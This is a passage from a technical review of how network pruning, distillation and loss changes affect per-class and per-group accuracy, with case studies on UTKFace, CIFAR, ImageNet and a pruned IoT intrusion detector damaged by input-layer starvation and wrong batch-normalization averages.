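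| | Unpruned | 85% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 92.5% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, training photographs | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Others, training photographs | 99.5% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 69.4% |
| White, new photographs | 90.6% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Others, new photographs | 29.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

On training photographs, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points for the Others class and by 3 for White faces, which matches the pattern Tran and colleagues describe. On new photographs, accuracy hardly changed for Others and fell by about 4 points for White faces. It fell most for Indian faces, from 80.7% to 73.8%.

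The unpruned network had apparently memorised the training photographs labelled "Others", since it classified nearly all of them correctly but fewer than a third of the new ones. Pruning removed much of what it had memorised, which had been of little use on new faces. The gradients and Hessians in the theory come from training photographs, so the theory could be correct for those photographs without predicting how pruning affects the people who use the classifier.

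This shows that researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same dataset depending on which photographs they count. It doesn't prove that the drop Tran and colleagues found was only lost memorisation, because the two studies used different networks and pruning methods.

"Others" is also an odd group from which to generalize about small groups. It is poorly defined and hard to classify as well as rare, so its losses can't be put down to size alone. *Balancing Act* notes that the developers of another pruning method dropped the group from UTKFace because they considered the label ambiguous. At 90% sparsity, leaving it out raised accuracy on new photographs from 79.5% to 86.7%.

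*Balancing Act* also tested a version of the equal-loss remedy. At 92.5% sparsity, this version raised accuracy for Others from 69.4% to 82.5% on training photographs, but only from 28.5% to 30.9% on new ones, a gain about as large as the variation between seeds.

They object to equal losses on other grounds too. If the unpruned network is 90% accurate on one group and 30% on another, pruning didn't cause that gap, yet the remedy tries to close it. They would instead cap each group's loss of accuracy relative to the network's:

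$$\bigl(a_g^{(0)} - a_g^{(t)}\bigr) - \bigl(A^{(0)} - A^{(t)}\bigr) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a_g$ is a group's accuracy, $A$ is overall accuracy, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, for example, if the network loses five points of accuracy, no group may lose more than six. This limit kept accuracy on Others at 95.4% on training photographs, although accuracy on White faces fell to 93.2%, lower than with no remedy. On new photographs, accuracy on Others was 31.8%. The researchers conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, reliably reduced the uneven effects of pruning on unseen data.

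### Using the expansion to choose weights

More recent work applies the expansion to individual weights instead of whole networks. *FairCompressAgent* (2026), a system that chooses and tests compression methods, drops the gradient term and gives each weight the score

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_i^2\,\bigl(h_{u,i} - \beta\, h_{p,i}\bigr)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change to the weight, $h_{u,i}$ and $h_{p,i}$ are the curvatures of the loss for the worse-served and the better-served group, and $\beta$ sets how much the better-served group counts. The system prefers to change weights with low scores.

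Because the score depends on the actual change to each weight, it avoids the looseness of a bound based only on total length. But it can favour levelling down. With $\beta = 1$, a weight with a curvature of 1 for the worse-served group and 3 for the better-served one gets a negative score, while a weight that neither group needs scores zero. The rule would therefore remove the useful weight first, even though this raises the estimated loss of both groups. *FairCompressAgent* uses the score only for ranking, and fully evaluates the compressed network after further training.

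*Fair-GPTQ* (2025), a method for rounding the weights of language models with less bias, keeps the gradient term. Its formula depends on differences in how the model represents paired inputs, and its experiments suggest that the gradient is important. This supports one of Tran and colleagues' points, that a term that is safe to ignore for the average loss can matter when the aim is to treat two groups alike.

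## Training a model of fixed size to do better on hard classes

Alnemari and colleagues changed the size of the network and kept the training the same, while other researchers have changed only the training. If accuracy on the hard classes then rises, size alone can't have caused the earlier failures. Nearly all of these experiments use image datasets with the same number of training images per class, so rarity doesn't explain the failures on those datasets.

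### What makes a class hard

A class can be hard because another class looks like it. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five related classes, and according to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, networks mostly confuse classes within a group and rarely confuse classes from different groups. Some pairs of groups are also harder to tell apart than others. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 groups distinguished flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but did much worse on some other pairs.

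Just before its last layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and these vary more within hard classes than within easy ones. Cui and colleagues found this, and so did Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, which measured how widely the images of each ImageNet class scatter around the average features of that class. On handwritten digits, where every class is easy, the scatter was less than a thousandth of the length of the average feature vector, compared with about a third on ImageNet. The scatter may be more a result of the difficulty than a cause of it, since a network that hasn't learned what the images of a class have in common will give them different features.

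Difficulty varies within classes too. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, looked for the point in training at which a network stops drawing the images of a class together and starts spreading them apart. They called an image hard if the network still misclassified it at that point. On MNIST, adding 3,250 easy images to the training set raised accuracy on easy test images from 47% to 80%, but adding 5,000 hard images raised accuracy on hard test images only from 17% to 24%. Pukowski and Lu think that hard images come from regions of the data where a network needs more examples to learn anything. Mislabelled or illegible digits could produce the same result, because a network would misclassify them too.

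### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a setting called temperature controls how much the teacher's probabilities tell the student about the wrong classes. If the network's raw score for class $i$ is $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores a picture 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. At a temperature of 1, the teacher's probabilities are 88%, 12% and under 1%. At a temperature of 4, they are 53%, 32% and 15%, which gives the student a stronger hint that the cat looks more like a dog than a ship. At a temperature of 40, they are 35%, 34% and 31%, which are so close to equal that the hint nearly disappears.

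Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (*What's Left After Distillation?*, 2024) trained ResNet-18 students on ImageNet, some from the labels alone and some with a ResNet-50 teacher that was 76.1% accurate. They divided each class's accuracy by the overall accuracy and used Welch's t-test to check whether this ratio differed between two sets of five networks.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Classes that differ from the student trained alone | Classes that differ from the teacher |
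|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.6% | – | – |
| Teacher, temperature 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| Teacher, temperature 5 | 69.9% | 190 | 218 |
| Teacher, temperature 10 | 70.8% | 408 | 86 |
| Teacher, temperature 40 | 69.0% | 223 | 238 |

(The paper's discussion says that 10% to 41% of classes differ between teacher and student, and 10% to 32% between the two kinds of student. For this pair of designs, its own tables show the upper figures the other way round: 41% between the students and 31% between teacher and student. With a pair of vision transformers, they reach 45% and 40%.)

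As in the ImageNet pruning study, chance alone would flag about 50 classes, so most of the 408 flagged classes probably reflect real effects. On the two datasets with only ten classes, CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers, the tests flagged 17 of 360 comparisons across temperatures from 2 to 10. That is 4.7%, about what chance alone would produce, though the researchers take the occasional flagged class as a sign of uneven effects.

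The size of a network doesn't determine which classes it is relatively bad at. On ImageNet, two sets of networks with the same design and about 11 million weights each had different strengths and weaknesses on hundreds of classes, purely because they were trained differently. At a temperature of 10, the student's pattern of accuracy across classes was also close to the teacher's, even though the student was five points less accurate overall.

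These counts don't show whether the hard classes gained or lost accuracy. The ratio test may also flag some easy classes only because they had too little room to improve. When the aggregate accuracy rises from 68.6% to 70.8%, a class at 98% would have to reach 101% to keep its ratio.

### When the teacher is wrong

An earlier study did measure accuracy on the worst classes. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, compared ImageNet students with the same networks trained on labels alone. The changes are in percentage points:

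| Teacher | Student | Average accuracy | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

Ten ImageNet classes have only 500 test images in total, so the losses range from about two images to 19. A loss of two images is not meaningful on its own, but six losses out of six are harder to dismiss.

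On CIFAR-100, distilling a ResNet-56 from a teacher of the same design raised its average accuracy from 73.3% to 75.2%, and its accuracy on its ten worst classes from 52.1% to 54.7%.

Lukasik and colleagues think that distillation does harm where the teacher is confidently wrong, because the student copies the mistakes. Their explanation fits the difference between the two datasets. On its ten worst ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 trained on labels alone was right only 24% of the time, so a teacher like it would give the student the wrong answer more often than not. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figure was 52%. Distillation doesn't always harm rare classes. When the researchers made some CIFAR-10 classes up to 100 times rarer than others, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class from 60% to 65%.

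Their remedy is to trust the teacher less on classes it predicts badly. Each class gets its own weight for the teacher's probabilities, and the true label gets the rest:

$$\alpha_y = \max\Bigl(0,\ \bar p_y - \frac{1-\bar p_y}{L-1}\Bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the number of classes and $\bar p_y$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the right answer on images of class $y$. The researchers estimate $\bar p_y$ from images they kept out of the teacher's training, because a large teacher gets nearly all its training images right. With 100 classes and an average probability of 30%, the weight is 0.29. The weight reaches zero only if the average probability is no higher than chance, which is 1% here, although the researchers describe the rule as ignoring a teacher that is wrong on average.

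On CIFAR-100, the remedy raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 54.7% with ordinary distillation to 56.4%, without lowering average accuracy. Assigning the same weights to classes at random removed the benefit, so it matters which classes the student learns from labels. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 23.6% without a teacher, 22.0% with ordinary distillation and 23.2% with the remedy. The remedy therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to distillation but did not improve on training without a teacher.

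### Can a student be fairer than its teacher?

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also compared groups of people, and report that high temperatures can make a student fairer than its teacher. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the network gives a positive answer, whether or not the answer is right. The equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. The figures below are in percentage points, and zero is best. In the CelebA task, the network decides whether someone is smiling, and the groups are people labelled young and everyone else. In the Trifeature task, the network names the shape in an artificial image, and the groups are colours.

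| | Student alone | Student, temperature 10 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, demographic parity | 10.6 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| CelebA, equalized odds | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Trifeature, demographic parity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Trifeature, equalized odds | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The student is clearly fairer with a teacher than without one, by both measures. But it beats the teacher only on demographic parity, which can be weak evidence of fairness, as the Trifeature result shows. The Trifeature teacher is 100% accurate, so its 3.6-point gap must come from shapes that are slightly more common in some colours than in others. A student can get a smaller gap than a perfect classifier only by making mistakes, and this one misclassified 7% of the images.

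Better evidence comes from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that the networks classified as toxic or harmless. The student beat the teacher on both measures when posts were grouped by whether they mentioned gender, but when they were grouped by whether they mentioned race, the student's equalized odds difference was still more than twice the teacher's.

### Wider margins for hard classes

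Zhu and colleagues changed the loss instead. The usual loss for an image depends on how far the score of the right class, $z_y$, leads the other scores. They divide every lead by a number $\gamma_y$ that is larger for some classes than for others:

$$\ell = \ln\Bigl[1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{(z_{y'} - z_y)/\gamma_y}\Bigr]$$

With a single rival class and a lead of 4, the loss is 0.018 if $\gamma_y$ is 1 and 0.127 if it is 2. In the second case, the network would have to double its lead to reduce the loss to 0.018. Training therefore keeps widening the lead on classes with a large $\gamma_y$ after it has nearly finished with the others. A second term in the loss pulls together images of the same class whose features are unusually far apart.

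The values of $\gamma$ come from an upper bound on the error rate. For $K$ classes and $N$ training images, let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector of class $k$, $s_k$ its scatter, and $\Lambda$ a limit on the size of the last layer's weights. Leaving out a small remainder, the bound is

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\text{training loss}}{\ln 2} + \frac{4\sqrt2\,\Lambda K}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|\mu_k\|^2+\|s_k\|^2}{\gamma_k^2}}$$

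Larger margins reduce the second term but make the first harder to reduce. If the average margin is fixed, the second term is smallest when

$$\gamma_k \propto \bigl(\|\mu_k\|^2+\|s_k\|^2\bigr)^{1/3}$$

so classes with more scatter get wider margins.

The theory is more useful as a source of ideas than as an explanation. On CIFAR-100, the right-hand side is at least about 6.6 for any network, so it doesn't limit the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. A network that scores every class equally gets 6.6, and larger features or weights add more to the second term than they can take off the first. The formula also depends only weakly on scatter. With the typical ImageNet ratio of one to three, doubling a class's scatter would widen its margin by about 9%.

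Even so, the method works well in practice. A ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 with the ordinary loss was 56.7% accurate on the hardest third of the classes. Giving every class the same margin made little difference (56.5%), but giving classes different margins raised accuracy to 60.4%, and adding the second loss term raised it to 61.9%. None of the 13 other methods compared raised accuracy on these classes by more than one percentage point. Two of them train directly for the worst classes, much as the equal-loss remedy for pruned networks does. Two methods that give extra weight to misclassified images lowered accuracy on the hardest third.

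On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.6% for cats, from 70.1% to 78.3% for birds and from 91.4% to 92.1% for automobiles. Every class improved, so the gap didn't narrow at the expense of the easier classes. The error rate fell by 24% for cats and 8% for automobiles, so the inequality shrank whether measured by accuracy or by error rate. However, the researchers used only a tenth of the training images for this test, to leave room for improvement. With the full training set and an ordinary loss, Pukowski and Osmani's ResNet-18 classified 89% of cats correctly, so a shortage of images probably explains much of the original gap.

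### What a change of training is worth in parameters

Zhu and colleagues also tested networks of very different sizes on CIFAR-100, which makes it possible to compare better training with more capacity:

| Network | Parameters | Loss | Overall | Easiest third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | ordinary | 68.7% | 83.3% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | margins | 70.9% | 84.4% | 56.7% |
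| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | ordinary | 70.9% | 84.5% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | margins | 73.9% | 85.9% | 61.9% |
| WideResNet-22-10 | 27 million | ordinary | 78.4% | 89.6% | 65.4% |
| WideResNet-22-10 | 27 million | margins | 81.2% | 90.7% | 70.2% |

With the new loss, ResNet-20 did almost exactly as well as an ordinary ResNet-32, which has 70% more parameters. On the hardest third of classes, the new loss raised ResNet-20's accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 12.4 points from a hundredfold increase in parameters. Changing the loss can therefore recover some of the accuracy a small network loses on hard classes without making the network bigger.

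The match with ResNet-32 also suggests that the new loss improved ResNet-20 in general without making it much fairer. Its errors fell by 8% on the hardest third of classes and 7% on the easiest third, leaving a 28-point gap between the two groups.

The ImageNet results are less convincing. The new loss raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch from 52.6% to 55.9% on the hardest third. But without the new loss, the model's overall accuracy was only 71.7%, while ResNet-50s reached over 76% in the studies by Hooker and colleagues and Lukasik and colleagues. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Cui and colleagues got 59.4% on the hardest third, which is higher than the 55.9% reached with the new loss. Part of the gain may therefore come from making up for a weak training recipe. The CIFAR-100 baseline doesn't have this problem, since Mohammadshahi and Ioannou got nearly the same accuracy from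 an ordinary ResNet-20.

### More images of the hard classes

Pukowski and Osmani left the loss alone and changed the mix of training images. To estimate how hard an image is, they recorded the lead of the right class over its strongest rival after each pass through the training set, and averaged it over all $E$ passes:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E}\Bigl(z_y^{(t)} - \max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

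A low average means a hard image. The lead can reveal more than the probability of the right class does. In one example, a network gave a picture of a frog a 49.7% chance of being a frog and a 48.8% chance of being a deer. The frog probability alone suggests medium difficulty, but the lead of only 0.9 percentage points suggests a hard image.

The researchers averaged these scores over ten networks and then within each class. They made each class's share of the training set proportional to its hardness, so a CIFAR-10 class 20% harder than average would go from 5,000 images to 6,000. A class 20% easier than average would lose its 1,000 easiest images. They also tried multiplying these changes by up to five.

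Duplicates barely helped, so the choice of extra images was important. Adding the hardest images from a diffusion model narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes from 4.3 points to 2.9 on CIFAR-10, and narrowed it similarly on CIFAR-100. Choosing synthetic images at random gave only about half the benefit. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on part of each dataset and added real images from the rest. This narrowed the gap by about one point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

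Average accuracy held steady or rose slightly, but accuracy on the easy classes fell. The networks had learned to predict the hard classes more often, which produced more false positives as well as more correct answers. The hard classes already tended to have the lowest precision, so the gap in precision widened. The change helps a user who wants to find every cat, but may not help if the user needs to rely on the answer "cat".

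### Below a million parameters

ResNet-18, which Pukowski and Osmani used, is much too big for a microcontroller. It has plenty of capacity for CIFAR-10 and still does worse on cats, so lack of capacity can't be the only reason some classes have lower accuracy. This doesn't show that a tiny network could do better on those classes.

The results for smaller networks are more informative. At one byte per weight, ResNet-20 needs about 270 KB and would fit in the 1 MB of storage on a typical microcontroller. ResNet-56, which gained from distillation on its ten worst classes, has about 850,000 parameters. At these sizes, better training raises accuracy on the hard classes by only a few percentage points, and they stay far behind the easy ones.

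ResNet-20 is twelve times the size of the 22,000-parameter network that Alnemari and colleagues trained. The smaller network may improve less, because wider margins mainly help a network that already fits its training images but does badly on new ones. Zhu and colleagues write that their bound is useful when the training loss is low, which they say large networks can often achieve. A network that is 42% accurate and about 42% confident probably doesn't fit its training images well. Training it to have a wider margin on oaks could then lower its accuracy on some other class.

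The gains on the hardest third are weak evidence of such a limit. They were 3.7 points for ResNet-20, 5.2 for ResNet-32 and 4.8 for the WideResNet. But in a variant of the two small designs, they were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.4 points.

Measuring the 22,000-parameter network's accuracy on each class of its training images would help show whether methods like these could help. If it classifies most of the training oaks correctly and fails only on new ones, they could. If it also fails on the training oaks, it may lack the capacity to tell them from maples, and a different loss could at best change how the errors are divided between the two classes.

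## Intrusion detectors that lost half their classes

A pruned network can stop recognising whole classes even when it still has enough weights to identify them. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (September 2026), Biswas pruned an intrusion detector, a program that monitors network traffic and flags attacks. Pruning halved its macro-F1. Nearly all of the loss depended on one layer with 192 weights, and most of it disappeared when Biswas corrected a few averages stored in the network, without changing any weights.

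### Seventeen damaged classes

The traffic comes from a laboratory set up like a smart home, with 105 devices such as cameras, plugs and speakers. Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (*CICIoT2023*, 2023) carried out 33 kinds of attack on these devices and also recorded harmless traffic, which makes 34 classes. Biswas used about 3.7 million records, each a list of 39 numbers describing a short stretch of traffic.

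The detector is a convolutional network with 29,730 parameters that slides small filters along this list. Biswas trained it from five seeds, removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, and trained the rest for eight more passes through the data. Average macro-F1 fell from 0.542 to 0.271, and accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2%.

The two accuracy figures seem to describe only one of the five networks, because they match its separate results on attacks and harmless traffic. That network's macro-F1 fell from 0.545 to 0.338, a loss of 38% rather than half. The other networks' scores after pruning ranged from 0.009 to 0.405. A 16-point loss in overall accuracy is far outside the usual tolerances, so an engineer checking it would have seen that something was wrong, but not which classes the network had lost.

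To count the damaged classes, Biswas compared each class's accuracy before and after pruning. If $\Delta_c$ is the drop for class $c$ and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of its accuracy across the unpruned networks, the class is damaged in one network when

$$\Delta_c \ge 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_c > 2\sigma_c$$

A class counts as damaged overall if this happens in at least three of the five networks. Seventeen classes did.

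The rule has some odd results. One kind of attack lost 40 points of accuracy on average but doesn't count, because the drop was large enough in only two networks. Another counts because it had large drops in three networks, even though gains in the other two left its average accuracy only 0.1 points lower.

The six web-based attacks and one kind of network scan never lost more than about 5 points, however heavily Biswas pruned the first layer. The unpruned network had apparently recognised at most about 5% of them, so their accuracy could not fall far enough to count as damage. As with the blond men in CelebA, the worst failures existed before pruning. Neto and colleagues had already found that networks classified the most common classes best and often mistook web-based attacks for other traffic. Of the other 27 classes in Biswas's test, 17 were damaged.

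### Ruling out lost capacity

The obvious explanation is that 5,823 remaining weights are too few for 34 classes. To test this, Biswas pruned two other designs to similar sizes, a small transformer and a perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.

| Network | Weights left | Macro-F1 lost | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 5,823 | 0.271 | 17 |
| Perceptron | 5,145 | 0.013 | 0 |
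| Perceptron | 3,007 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Transformer | 7,305 | 0.070 | 7 |
| Transformer | 3,987 | 0.096 | 8 |

The perceptron's performance barely dropped, even with half as many weights as the convolutional network. The transformer lost more, about a fifth of its macro-F1 at the smallest size, but didn't collapse. This comparison alone can't rule out lost capacity as the cause, because some designs make better use of their weights than others, as ScaleCNN and MobileNetV2 did on CIFAR-100.

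In a second test, for each collapsed class, Biswas fitted a simple classifier to the features that feed the pruned convolutional network's last layer. The AUC was above 0.9 for each of them, so the features still separated these classes from other traffic. Replacing only the last layer with a newly trained, unpruned one raised macro-F1 to 0.526.

### A first layer with 192 weights

The detector's first layer has 64 filters with three weights each, or 192 weights. The second layer has 24,576 weights and the last has 4,352. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer leaves the first with 38 weights for its 64 filters.

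A filter that loses all three weights produces the same output whatever the traffic looks like. If pruning removes a share $s$ of the weights at random, the chance that a filter keeps at least one is

$$1 - s^3$$

At 80% sparsity the formula gives 0.49, so about 31 of the 64 filters should stay connected to the input. Biswas counted about 35 on average, so 46% were cut off. The formula doesn't depend on the number of filters, so widening the layer doesn't keep a larger share of them connected. A version with 128 filters still lost 0.191 in macro-F1.

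This is a milder form of layer-collapse, a known problem in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed instead. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied layer-collapse in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* and found that random pruning, which takes about the same share from every layer, empties the smallest layer first. Biswas calls the milder form input-layer starvation.

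The most direct test is to prune the same network without starving its first layer. Biswas did this in two ways, by leaving the first layer alone and by removing the smallest weights in the network as a whole:

| What the recipe removes | First-layer weights left | All weights left | Macro-F1 lost | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of every layer | 38 | 5,823 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 80% of every layer except the first | 192 | 5,977 | 0.013 | 2 |
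| The smallest 80% in the whole network | 136 | 5,824 | 0.014 | 0 |

Keeping 154 more weights prevented nearly all of the loss, and global pruning did the same without keeping any extra weights. The best and worst networks also ended up much closer together. Pruning gradually, with removed weights allowed to return, helped less. The loss was 0.165 when every layer was pruned by the same share and 0.029 with global pruning.

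Global pruning worked here because the first layer's weights were relatively large, which may not be true in other networks. When Tanaka and colleagues removed the smallest weights from untrained networks, the widest layers were the first to lose all their weights.

Biswas then varied the dose, removing different shares of the first layer while keeping the other layers at 80% sparsity. If starvation was the cause, the damage should grow with the dose, and starving the perceptron in the same way should make it fail too. Both happened. These are the losses of macro-F1:

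| Weights left in the first layer | 998 | 192 | 96 | 38 | 19 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.271 | 0.468 | 0.526 |
| Perceptron | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.178 | 0.323 | – | – |

The perceptron had seemed so robust because its first layer normally has 9,984 weights, so an ordinary compression recipe would never leave it with 38.

The number of surviving weights matters less than where they are. With 96 weights left in the convolutional network's first layer, the loss was 0.018 when Biswas spread them over all 64 filters and 0.212 when the weights filled 32 filters completely. At 38 weights, spreading them as widely as possible no longer helped, probably because a filter with a single weight can't compare neighbouring numbers.

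Biswas also trained networks that had only 32 filters from the start. With all 96 first-layer weights intact and the other layers pruned by 80%, these lost just 0.021, so 32 filters are enough for this task. The 0.212 loss came from removing filters from a network that had learned to use 64, and eight more passes of training didn't undo it.

### Wrong averages in batch normalization

Part of the reason lies in batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel of a layer's output to a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about one. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, explain that it works differently in training and in use. During training, the network calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of examples. In use there may be only one example, so the network relies on stored values, usually running averages from training. With an output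 $x$, a stored mean $\mu$ and a stored variance $\sigma^2$, the calculation is

$$y = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second formula updates the stored mean after every batch, here with a common choice of weights. If a channel's true mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, but the stored mean is 3.5, every output of that channel is too high by 0.75. The network then makes its decisions from shifted values that it never saw in training.

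Wu and Johnson showed that running averages can lag behind while the weights are still changing. They recommend passing a few thousand examples through the finished network and recalculating the averages. Biswas did this for the damaged detectors, using about 800,000 training records without labels. Macro-F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.502, which cut the loss to 0.039, and the number of damaged classes fell from 17 to one. The worst network's macro-F1 rose from 0.009 to 0.519.

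Correcting the means alone gave the whole improvement, and correcting the variances alone gave almost none. Most of the stored means in the first layer were nearly exact, but a few were off by as much as 0.77 standard deviations.

These results roughly split the original loss of 0.271 into three parts. About 0.013 remains even when the first layer is intact, and can be attributed to pruning the other layers. About 0.026 more remains when the first layer is starved but the averages are right. The other 0.232, or 85%, came from wrong averages. The detector could therefore still recognise most of the classes it seemed to have lost, even with nearly half of its filters removed.

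It isn't clear why the means were wrong. Biswas suggests that the running average is noisy when only a few channels carry the signal for rare classes, but ordinary noise seems much too small. The mean of 4,096 randomly chosen records is typically off by $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016 standard deviations, and the running average reduces this to about 0.004. The largest error was nearly 200 times that. A result in the study's supplement is also evidence against the explanation, because a fresh running average of the same kind, taken over the finished network, repaired all five detectors about as well. Something during the extra training must have displaced the means, possibly a quirk of the training code. Recording the batch means during that training, as Biswas proposes, would probably identify the cause.

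The same repair, recalculating the averages, has also restored accuracy in much larger networks, though for a different reason. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, found that removing weights makes each layer's outputs vary less, while the stored variances stay the same. The loss compounds across layers. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only 7% is left at the end, and the network gives nearly the same answer for every image. The repair raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a large ImageNet network with 80% of its weights removed, from under 4.1% to 78.9% without training any weights. In the detectors, recalculating the averages helped only after the extra training, not straight after pruning.

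Recalculation doesn't always restore a network. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, removed 90% of the weights of a ResNet-50 without further training. Recalculating the averages brought its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 28.0%, and also rescaling each channel separately raised it to 55.6%. Recalculation can do harm when pruning is light. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in networks that communicate by brief pulses, averages recalculated from 2,000 examples added more error than they removed when sparsity was below about 40%.

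Changing the recipe or recalculating the averages fixed most of this detector's problem without making the network bigger. An engineer who saw classes fail after pruning might have wrongly concluded that the network was now too small and chosen a bigger chip. The problem is easy to run into because the documentation of a standard pruning toolkit demonstrates layer-by-layer pruning first. Biswas looked at three recent papers on pruned intrusion detectors, and none mentioned sparing the first layer or gave results for individual classes.

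A quick check is to count the first-layer filters that still have at least one weight. In these experiments, losses were small when more than about 85% of the filters did and large when fewer than about 65% did, with no tests in between.

### Misattributed traffic and false alerts

The pruned detector still noticed most attacks but misidentified their type more often. In the network with the most detailed results, the share of attacks classified as harmless fell from 4.4% to 0.9%, while the share labelled with the correct attack type fell from 71% to 57%. A wrong label could lead people responding to an alert to investigate the wrong problem.

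After pruning, the same network flagged 82% of harmless records as attacks, up from 32%. Yet its F1 for telling attacks from harmless traffic rose from 0.969 to 0.972, because harmless records make up only about 5% of the test set. Anyone who checked only this F1 would have thought pruning had improved the detector.

Pruning raised the average share of harmless records that set off false alerts from 29% to 56% across the five networks. But the pruned networks varied widely, flagging 5%, 15%, 80%, 82% and 99%, so two of them raised far fewer false alerts than a typical unpruned network. Leaving the first layer unpruned brought the average rate to 31%, and recalculating the networks' averages brought it to 33%.

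Biswas also tested whether the mislabelling was predictable, using some of the networks to find the kinds of attack that pruning made hardest to name and the others to measure the result on new records. Detectors with a heavily pruned first layer mislabelled these attacks 72% of the time, compared with 50% when the first layer was spared and 47% without pruning. Pruning therefore tends to affect the same kinds of attack in separately trained networks, although the unpruned networks already made about two-thirds as many errors on them as those with a heavily pruned first layer.

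### The loss that remains

When the first layer was left unpruned, two classes still lost accuracy. Both were flood attacks, which overwhelm a device with traffic. The dataset separates floods sent by one machine from floods sent by several, but the pruned network's features barely distinguish the two when the type of traffic is the same. This resembles the confusion between maples and oaks. For one type of flood, accuracy fell by 21 points on the single-machine version and rose by 18 points on the multi-machine version.

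Global pruning left no damaged classes by the study's rule, but the same single-machine flood class lost 30 points on average. It was not counted as damaged because the drop was large enough in only two of the five networks. The remaining macro-F1 loss of 0.013 or 0.014 is small partly because gains on one class offset losses on another.

The data may make some of these errors unavoidable. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) audited 46.8 million records from what appears to be the full version of the same dataset. More than half were exact duplicates, and about 2.5% of the distinct records appeared under more than one label. When identical records have different labels, no classifier can get them all right. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes wrong labels as a common problem in such datasets, because researchers usually label records using the time of an attack and the addresses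 involved.

The way the records were made could also inflate the scores of every detector tested on them. Neto and colleagues averaged measurements over 100 packets for floods but over 10 for harmless traffic and most other attacks. Averages over more packets vary less, so a detector may partly learn to recognise how many packets were averaged. This affects both pruned and unpruned detectors, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison between recipes.

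Biswas repeated the main experiment on TON_IoT, a much smaller dataset with ten classes. The usual recipe again lowered the convolutional network's macro-F1 by about half, a loss of 0.256. Sparing the first layer reduced this loss to 0.065, but recalculating the averages only reduced it to 0.160. Recalculation was also less effective in the perceptron with 38 first-layer weights, where it reduced the loss from 0.323 to 0.182. Starvation can therefore destroy abilities that correct averages don't restore.

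Biswas set criteria before each experiment and reports that 38 were met and 34 were not. One failed prediction was that the collapse would start at the same number of surviving weights regardless of the layer's width. The failures narrow the explanation more than they undermine it, since exempting the first layer from pruning or pruning it heavily had large and consistent effects. However, the study has one author and uses only two tabular datasets, and there seems to be no independent replication.

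It also doesn't explain the uneven damage in large image networks, as Biswas acknowledges. Their first layers have thousands of weights, and the standard software for gradual pruning doesn't prune those layers. Small image networks may be more exposed, because the first layer of a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has only 432 weights, and removing 98% of the weights in every layer would leave it with about nine.

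## Compressed speech models and who they misunderstand

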